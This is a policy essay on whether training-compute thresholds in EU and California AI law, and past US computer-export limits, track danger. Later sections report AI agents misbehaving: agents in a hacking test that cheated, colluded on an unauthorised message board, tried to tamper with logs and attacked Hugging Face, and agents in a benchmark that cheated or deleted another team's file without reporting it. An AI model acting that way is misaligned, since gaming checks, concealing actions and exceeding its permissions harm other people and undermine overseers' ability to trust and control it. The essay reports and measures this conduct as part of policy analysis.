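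The criteria for the review are nonetheless promising. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that they have crossed the threshold. The legislature presumably had auditors and journalists in mind, but a foreign government would also want to be able to verify this. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. New York has its own statute, so a change in California would not apply there, and the two states' thresholds could differ.

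### How many models are above each line?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the newest from mid-2025. Sorting them by the year their developers first announced them shows how quickly the EU's category filled up.

| Year announced | New models at or above 10^25 | Running total | New models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
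| 2024 | 18 | 22 | 0 |
| 2025, to about midyear | 11 | 33 | 2 |

The four models of 2023 match Hacker's guess at the time. The two models above 10^26 FLOP are Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch AI labels the Claude estimate speculative.

Published counts of models above the EU's line range from 12 to more than 30. The 33 models Epoch AI counted came from 12 companies, so the lower figure may be a count of developers. Counting developers would be sensible, since the Act's duties fall on the provider, but it makes the category look much smaller.

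Even the figure of 33 depends on several choices. Epoch AI does not count later versions built on the same base model separately, and it leaves out 22 models that it thinks are probably below the threshold but can't rule out. It also counts models at exactly 10^25, while the Act's presumption applies only above that. Its list therefore includes Inflection-2, which Inflection AI reported at exactly 10^25, though the presumption would not apply to that model.

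A bigger difficulty is that many developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate training compute. Meta disclosed the size and training data of Llama 3.1-405B, and the usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For some other models, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put Claude 3 Opus, listed at 1.6 × 10^25, below the 10^25 threshold. Ten of the 33 entries are marked speculative, and eight of these have no numerical estimate.

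Epoch AI also projects that around 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If so, California's category will contain about as many models when its first review is due as the EU's did in mid-2025. The gap of about a year and a half is consistent with the largest training runs growing fourfold a year, which would raise compute tenfold in about 20 months. It also means that if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the new threshold would cover as many models within two years as the old one did in mid-2025.

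### Has the EU used its power to revise?

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without reopening the whole text, although either Parliament or the member states can block it. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. The Commission decides when a change has become necessary, which weakens the duty implied by "shall".

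By 2025 the EU was under pressure both to lower its threshold and to raise it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a strong model that took relatively little computation to train. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, observed that lowering the threshold would reflect DeepSeek's achievement, while raising it would suit the EU's wider campaign to reduce regulatory burdens. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, had suggested that the existing threshold covered many models.

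France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the classification. Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophic risks from AI, so easing the burden on companies such as Mistral is unlikely to have been his main reason. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

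*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Work on the criteria for systemic risk was on a second list of "de-prioritised" items. If these are the criteria by which the Commission can designate a model regardless of its compute, the threshold will still determine how most models are classified.

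In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

The EU then amended the AI Act itself through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed several of the Act's deadlines, according to the law firm Cobalt. The regulation did not change the compute threshold. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows Article 51 with the same 10^25 and the same instruction to the Commission. Lawmakers may have seen no need to change a number that the Commission could change on its own.

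No delegated act appears to have followed, and the threshold seems to have still been 10^25 in late 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk AI, and that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission may therefore have left the threshold unchanged because it had a backlog of other work, in which case the lack of change would be weak evidence that it still thought the figure was right.

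Critics are right that the numbers were frozen for the first three years, but that is a weaker guide to the future, because the EU can act quickly once the Commission decides to, and California must at least review its definitions every year. This is awkward for a rival, since the European number has been constant but could change tenfold within months, on no published schedule.

### What happened to the limits on computer exports

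The United States has tried to keep a compute threshold up to date before. In the 1990s it required a licence to export powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China. It measured the computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas the AI thresholds are based on the total operations in a training run. The export limits were closer to a danger line than the AI thresholds are, because they were meant to keep certain machines away from the weapons designers of potential adversaries.

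Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office), followed the limits for years. The main steps for Russia, China and similar countries were these:

| Date | Licence required above |
|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all users |
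| By the end of 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, under a new formula |

Presidents revised the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised them nearly a thousandfold. They cited the rapid progress of computers, which was real. A single H100 chip today is, very roughly, 5,000 times as fast as the last MTOPS limit.

Even as the limits rose, they lagged behind the computing power available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people were linking ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit was 28,000. The limit applied to single machines, so a buyer could get around it by buying many small ones and linking them. A research centre in India, one of the countries the limits covered, had built such a cluster. Government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS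 had become an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which machines needed a licence.

But GAO had also questioned the evidence for an earlier increase in the limits. In 1998 testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, it found that foreign suppliers did not offer computers above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries without restriction, which weakened the claim that American limits were pointless. In another review, *Export Controls: National Security Risks and Revisions To Controls on Computers*, GAO complained that the government had never clearly explained which security interests each performance level protected.

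Congress had tried to force such an explanation. Under a 1998 law, a president who changed the limit had to report on whether foreign countries could supply computers between the old and new limits, what military uses those computers had, and how such uses would affect American security. GAO then reviewed the president's reasons.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the increase in the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The process began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would take the business if the limit wasn't raised. The president's report named ten companies as makers of such servers, but GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was producing any. The Commerce Department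 had not formally studied foreign supply. Its officials said this was because industry had made its case informally.

The security analysis was also thin. Defense Department officials told GAO that the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS was "driven by the market" and by what the administration believed it could control, not by what the computers could do for a foreign military. Yet computers at or below that limit met 98 per cent of the department's own military computing needs. The US nuclear weapons agency had concluded in 2001 that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers, and the new limit was 19 times that figure.

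The Commerce Department rejected GAO's findings and said its review had been thorough. The State Department conceded several gaps but defended the decision, because countries could cluster smaller machines and the government could no longer control high-performance computing effectively. However, a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that clusters did not match the capabilities of a single powerful machine. If the State Department was right, raising the limit was reasonable, because the lower limit burdened American exporters without any benefit. But in that case 190,000 MTOPS was the level below which Washington could not control computers effectively, and a Chinese official would have been wrong to infer that Washington considered a 150,000 MTOPS computer harmless in Chinese hands.

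The increase also left Western countries without a common danger line. Thirty-three countries, including the United States, coordinated their controls through a forum called the Wassenaar Arrangement. The other members kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS, so in 2002 the US limit was nearly seven times theirs.

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a formula that measured performance better. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops was no easier to explain, because officials had collected a lot of data but had not documented how they got from the data to the number. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions attached, and 28 of them would need no licence under the new limit. The Defense Department replied that it was impractical to list every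 military use of computers when the technology changed so fast. That may well be true, but it means the government was moving a security limit without being able to say which military uses fell above or below it.

### What a rival could learn from a revision

The EU now faces much the same choice. If it keeps the threshold at 10^25, more models that nobody regards as exceptional will enter the category, and a rival will learn almost nothing when another one crosses the line. If the threshold had grown fourfold a year since December 2023, as the largest training runs have, it would now be around 6 × 10^26, well above California's.

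If the Commission raises the threshold, a rival will have to guess why. France and Germany have made their commercial motive fairly plain, but an increase could also reflect Bengio's wish for a better-targeted law, or simply the wording of the Act. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model with GPT-4's abilities stops meeting the standard as the frontier advances, even if it could do as much harm as it could in 2023. The Commission could therefore properly raise the threshold even if it were just as worried about the models this would release from the extra duties.

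A published formula, such as a fixed fraction of the largest known training run, would remove some of the guesswork and give lobbyists fewer chances to influence the number. But such a threshold would rise as training runs grew, so it could never mark a point that a government did not want developers to pass.

Published reasons might help more. Presidents still followed the market under the 1998 export law, but they had to make a case about military danger, and GAO's audits showed anyone, including foreign governments, how weak that case was. California's yearly review could provide something similar if the Department of Technology explains what models on either side of a proposed line can do. The AI Act requires less of the Commission, which must keep the threshold in line with the state of the art but need not show which dangers lie between the old number and the new one.

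## Does the amount of training compute measure danger?

If the European Commission raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, about thirty known models would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. A rival could learn about danger from the change only if those models were less dangerous than the ones above the new threshold.

Training compute is a fair guide to general ability among models of about the same age that were built in similar ways. It is a much worse guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, and equally capable models can behave very differently.

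### The case for counting operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls steadily as training compute grows, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, whether the increase is from 10^22 to 10^23 or from 10^25 to 10^26. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues studied much smaller models than today's, and later researchers revised the details, but bigger training runs have continued to produce better models.

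The link between training compute and capability is clearest when the difference in compute is large. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2 (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*), and it is clearly more capable. Other factors can much more easily outweigh a tenfold difference, such as the one between the EU's threshold and California's.

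*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds on the grounds that more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, since people can misuse a capable model in more ways and will rely on it more heavily. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these links is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

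The scaling law also has no sudden jump at 10^25, 10^26 or any other amount of compute. Particular abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which could give a government a reason to choose one threshold over another, but only if someone could predict where they would appear. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, finds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities emerge at which scale. She adds that neither the US government nor the EU justified choosing its number over a larger or smaller one.

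Compute's practical advantages are easier to defend. It can be estimated before training, and it is hard to game. A company could tune a model to do badly on a safety test while keeping its real abilities, but training with less compute and the same methods produces a worse model.

Cost keeps most companies below the threshold. At an optimistic rental price for chips, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and that for a 10^26 run about $70 million, which is too expensive for most start-ups and universities. Belfield thought that international rules could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. But cost excludes fewer companies as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast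 of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look. Officials would then use better evidence, such as capability tests, to decide which precautions a model needs. They compare this filter to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks. Pistillo and colleagues also defend thresholds as practical in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), but they accept that regulators need capability tests and monitoring after release.

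Heim and Koessler say that regulators impose duties on large models because the models might pose a high level of risk, without being sure that they do. This is a good defence of the laws, but a danger line would require the stronger claim that models above it do pose a high risk. Heim and Koessler think a threshold marks roughly where officials stop being confident that a model is safe. They expect the threshold to rise as people understand the models better, even if tolerance for danger stays the same.

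They also show that the models a fixed threshold covers depend on the date. In mid-2024 they placed leading models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The American threshold of 10^26 therefore covered only models beyond the frontier, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 covered the frontier. They described a third option, a threshold below the frontier, as "a very cautious approach". By February 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate, Grok-3 had used 46 times the EU's threshold. The EU's threshold had become the very cautious option, although the EU had not chosen that.

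### Working out a model's total

The usual formula for training compute counts six operations per parameter for each training token. Two are for passing the token through the model, where each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The other four are for calculating how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much work.

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (six times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion tokens), which is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below California's.

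DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts, a kind of model that sends each token through only some of its parameters. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, so the compute estimate uses the smaller number. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

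The table shows the formula's results for these two models and three others whose developers published the figures. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | No |
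| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |

The choice between active and total parameters can decide whether a law applies. Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would put its training compute at 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU's threshold. Hooker complained in 2024 that the rules did not specify how to treat mixtures of experts. The natural reading is that the rules count operations a developer actually performs, and a token causes no operations in the experts it skips.

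In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the training compute. The EU's presumption therefore covers Llama but not V3, the stronger model, which the Commission would have to designate separately. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B only five months earlier, so age explains little of the difference.

Hooker, who collected similar reversals, points out that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training text, and Meta trained its small model on much more text than Falcon's developers used. Falcon's training compute was therefore only about five times as large. Comparing models by parameter count makes compute look like a worse guide to ability than it is, but the weaker model still used more compute, which is awkward for anyone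 who treats compute as a measure of ability.

### What efficiency does to a fixed number

DeepSeek-V3 is an example of a general trend in which better designs, data and training methods reduce the computation developers need for a given level of performance. Using language models from 2012 to 2023, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this amount had halved about every eight months.

If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months after December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on 10^25, it would fall by a factor of about 22.6 (2^4.5) in three years. By December 2026, a developer could match the performance of a 10^25 model from 2023 with about 4.4 × 10^23 operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computation would cost about $300,000.

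The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of roughly five to fourteen months for each halving, which would put today's equivalent of the original threshold between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24. Their data also end before the threshold existed. But even at the slowest of these rates, a model trained with just over a sixth of the threshold compute can now do what a model at the threshold could do in 2023.

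If 10^25 marked a dangerous level of ability in 2023, the threshold should therefore have fallen a long way. Yet the pressure in Brussels has mostly been to raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that specialists who studied the EU's threshold recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. A threshold that followed the largest training runs, to keep the same handful of leading companies under supervision, would now be around 6 × 10^26. That is more than a thousand times higher than a threshold adjusted to keep the same abilities under supervision.

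Heim and Koessler give two reasons for not lowering a threshold as fast as efficiency improves. Society may learn to cope with a given ability, for instance because defenders use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their software, and a lower threshold would burden many small developers. Both reasons are sensible, but they make the number harder to interpret. If officials leave a threshold at 10^25 for three years, they may have judged that better defences exactly offset better algorithms, or they may not have considered the question.

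The problem is worse for anyone who wants a compute threshold to stop development. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system that would prevent training runs above a set amount of compute. They chose compute because tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. To keep the limit current, they suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score on broad ability tests with less compute than earlier models needed. The limit would have to fall repeatedly to keep matching the same level of ability, and no enacted law works this way.

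Falling compute requirements also let more people reach a dangerous ability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that progress in hardware and software will make a growing number of risky capabilities achievable on chips that no government controls. A compute threshold works best for predicting who will reach a new ability first, since the first developer usually needs an enormous training run. It works much less well for finding everyone who reaches that ability two years later. A state that mainly fears a rival's decisive lead may care most about who gets there first, but one that fears terrorists with biological weapons also has to worry about those who get there later.

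### Ability that the training total misses

A developer can also pass one model's abilities to another through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the text or other outputs of a large "teacher" model. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but took fewer than 10^25 operations to train.

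Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by Llama 3.1 405B. Writing the text would take about 8.1 × 10^23 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token, and training the smaller model would take another 4.8 × 10^22. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the smaller model's total there would be about 8.6 × 10^23, less than a tenth of its threshold. In California, the total could be as low as 4.8 × 10^22, counting only the training. Neither total includes the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B, though the smaller model benefits from that training.

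The student model would usually be weaker than its teacher. The Commission could still classify it as having systemic risk based on benchmarks, but it would then be relying on those tests, because the model's training compute would not prompt a review.

Regulators must also decide whether to count the compute used for reinforcement learning after pre-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that the scaling laws described pre-training, and that later training usually added only about 1 per cent to the total, or up to 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. But in July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". If the two stages use equal amounts of compute, counting only pre-training leaves out half of the total.

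The EU and California avoided this mistake by counting later training as well as pre-training. But their totals add two kinds of computation that may improve a model at different rates, and the original scaling laws cover only pre-training. A model that used 10^26 operations for pre-training has the same legal total as one that split 10^26 operations equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, but no established scaling law predicts that the two will be equally capable.

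Later training can also improve a model far more than its share of the operations suggests. Hooker and her critics both cite an estimate that improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as multiplying the training compute by five to twenty. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model just above the EU threshold could perform like an unimproved model at California's, with hardly any change in its total training compute. Heim and Koessler reply that such improvements have limits and are unlikely to let a model skip several generations, partly because some of them work better on larger models.

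Some later training makes a model safer. Hooker imagines two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has learned to refuse harmful requests. A compute threshold treats them alike. California's rule can treat a safer model more strictly, because the operations used in safety training count towards the total.

The largest omission from training compute may be the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning or makes many attempts and chooses the best. A model with 100 billion parameters that generates ten million tokens on one problem uses about 2 × 10^18 operations. That is ten thousand times as many as a thousand-token answer requires, but only one five-millionth of the 10^25 threshold. A user could buy that extra computation without changing the model's training compute.

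Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had undercut compute thresholds in this way. It described them as acceptable for getting a few large laboratories to talk to the government, but too weak a basis for costly duties. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and argues that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier. He suggests that a system trained with 10^24 operations might, with heavy computation in use, match one that would otherwise need 10^26. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the real trade-off probably differs a great deal between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and hacking.

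The tools around a model also affect how dangerous it is. Hooker notes that a model with access to a search system can draw on knowledge it never learned in training, and that some models can read whole books while in use. Someone could give a model sensitive biological data this way without adding to its training compute.

Specialised models need less compute. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for particular biological tasks generally take about a hundredth as much compute to train as general-purpose models. Biden's order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Hooker found that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it about sixfold without seeming any riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. The European and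 Californian thresholds apply only to general-purpose models, so they don't indicate how much either government fears a small model built for biology.

### How Hooker's critique has held up

Hooker's warnings about small models and the computation used when a model runs look more convincing now than they did in 2024. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models have both appeared since then, and both fit her argument. Ansari, reviewing the literature in September 2026, finds broad agreement that compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but are not enough on their own.

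Other parts of her essay are out of date. She objected that the thresholds covered almost no model then in use and risked becoming "decorative". The EU's threshold now covers dozens of models, and its critics are more likely to complain that it covers too many. The leading companies have not given up on scale either, and the largest training runs have kept growing about fourfold a year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, argued that new risks would probably appear first in the models that used the most compute. That is still a reasonable assumption, even though other models may soon pose the same risks with much less compute.

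Heim and Koessler accuse Hooker of lacking nuance about what thresholds are for, and the two sides are partly addressing different questions. Hooker shows that compute is a poor measure of risk. Heim and Koessler agree, but reply that a threshold used as a filter needs only to be better than the other measures available before training. They have the stronger case on domestic regulation, because a company that the filter wrongly selects can explain itself to the regulator, whereas nobody is there to correct a foreign government that mistakes the filter for a danger line.

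As a remedy, Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentile of each year's models, and a risk index that combines several measures. The threshold would not measure danger, because it would cover the same share of models whether all of that year's models were harmless or all were dangerous. The index could do better, but only if its components other than compute measured danger.

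### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a practical test because the danger was real. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, sent three people to OpenAI for six days to study how the agents had behaved between 7 and 13 July. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a repost of METR's account, says that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

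The agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any of its tasks. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

Published figures don't show whether these agents were above or below a compute threshold. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or of the unreleased model that took part, and Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 stops in mid-2025. Given the growth in training runs, both models may well have exceeded 10^26, but no published estimate confirms this.

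Suppose the models did cross the threshold. The EU's law would then have required OpenAI to evaluate them if it placed them on the European market, and the attack happened during an evaluation. The threshold would have worked as a filter by sending a risky model to be tested, though the testing environment turned out to be unsafe. But it would have been nearly useless as a danger line, because the models would have crossed it during training in the same way as dozens of models that never attacked anyone.

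If training one of the models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, California's duties would not have applied to that model, but it could still have taken part in the same attack.

The number of agents also mattered, and training compute doesn't measure it. Twelve hundred copies of a model have the same training total as one copy. If each agent had written ten million tokens using 100 billion active parameters, together they would have needed about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. That is less than one four-thousandth of the EU's threshold, and neither law would have counted those operations. Yet agents that share their discoveries can do things that a lone agent probably could not. Hooker had pointed out in 2024 that the rules offered no guidance on agents that interact with one another or use tools.

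About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack. A discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quotes one that suspected another agent of uploading malicious datasets and decided not to take part. If the agents were copies of only a few models, as OpenAI's account suggests, then many that attacked and many that didn't were trained with the same amount of compute. In that case, much of the difference in their behavior must come from what they had read on the board and from chance.

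The attack was unusually large, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

### Could a cutoff have sorted the models that cheat?

A comparison published in December 2026 gives better evidence than a single attack of how danger varies between models. The security start-up Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries that an agent should respect. In one scenario,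 an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Gray Swan tested 20 models. These eight show the range, with some of the figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
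| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A compute threshold covers only models trained with more than a set amount of compute. It could cover Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash but not GPT-6.2 Astra only if both used more training compute than Astra. The developers have not published the figures, so this cannot be ruled out, but it is unlikely for Gemini 3.8 Flash because Google uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models. If Gemini 3.8 Flash used less compute than Gemini 4 Neon, any threshold between the two would have placed extra duties on Neon, which cheated in 8 per cent of runs, and none on Flash, which cheated in 63 per cent.

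Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not find a consistent relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat either. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI gave five models hacking tasks with explicit rules and used another AI model to look for violations. All five tried to cheat at least some of the time, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI concluded that the details of training, including training meant to make a model behave well, substantially shape this behaviour. Two models trained with the same amount of compute could therefore behave very differently.

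There is some reason to take cheating on a storage task seriously, although it is hardly a catastrophe and ranking models by how much they cheat does not show how dangerous they are. InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to cheat on a test.

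The better objection is that harm depends on both how often a model misbehaves and what it can do when it does. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same. GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, is also very good at hacking. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers switched off its cyber safeguards and had it attack a simulated company network in which they had planted no weaknesses. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

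If expected harm is the chance of misbehaviour multiplied by the damage it would cause, then GPT-6.2 Astra would be as dangerous as Gemini 3.8 Flash if its rare lapses each did about 78 times as much damage. A model that can break into a well-defended network could quite possibly do that much more damage. Training compute gives some indication of the potential damage, since it tends to rise with general ability, but it gives almost no indication of how often a model will misbehave. In Gray Swan's figures, that rate varies nearly eightyfold between models available in the same year.

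## Do legal triggers based on capabilities measure danger better?

A government can base a capability threshold on the ability it fears, such as breaking into well-defended computers, so the threshold measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does. But foreign governments have more trouble telling whether a model has crossed it, and developers can change it more easily, especially where the law lets them write it themselves.

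Existing laws use capabilities in three ways. The EU's AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones. It also lets the European Commission designate individual models below the compute threshold. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice leave developers to set their own capability thresholds.

### A standard that moves with the frontier

The AI Act in effect ranks models against each other. As the leading models improve, an older one can drop out of the systemic-risk class without becoming any less dangerous, and the leading models would belong in the class even if they were all harmless. A rival therefore can't tell from the class which ability EU regulators consider dangerous, or at what level.

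The European Commission explains in its guidance for companies that safeguards generally do not take a model out of the class. A model that refuses every harmful request still belongs there if it has the underlying ability. This makes sense because users often find ways around refusals, but it means membership depends on how much harm a model could do, not how likely the harm is.

### Designation below the compute threshold

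The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, tells it to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or substitutes such as the estimated cost, time or energy of training;
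- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it;
- the number of registered end users.

Only the evaluation results directly show what a model can do. Parameters, data and compute reflect how a developer built it, and user numbers measure its popularity. Popularity matters to a consumer regulator because a mediocre chatbot with a hundred million users can do widespread harm. It would matter much less to a state worried about a rival's superintelligence project. The Act does not specify each criterion's weight, although the Commission's guidance says autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

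This power could fill some of the compute threshold's gaps, such as its omission of DeepSeek-V3. But developers of models below the threshold do not have to notify the Commission, so officials would have to find such models themselves.

Nothing in the Commission's own documents indicates that it has ever designated a model this way. Its guidance, as of April 2026, explains the power but names no model. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers if those discussions fail. A rival therefore has no example of a small model that the Commission designated because of its capabilities.

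### Thresholds that developers write

Companies were setting capability thresholds before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, which largely made the industry practice compulsory.

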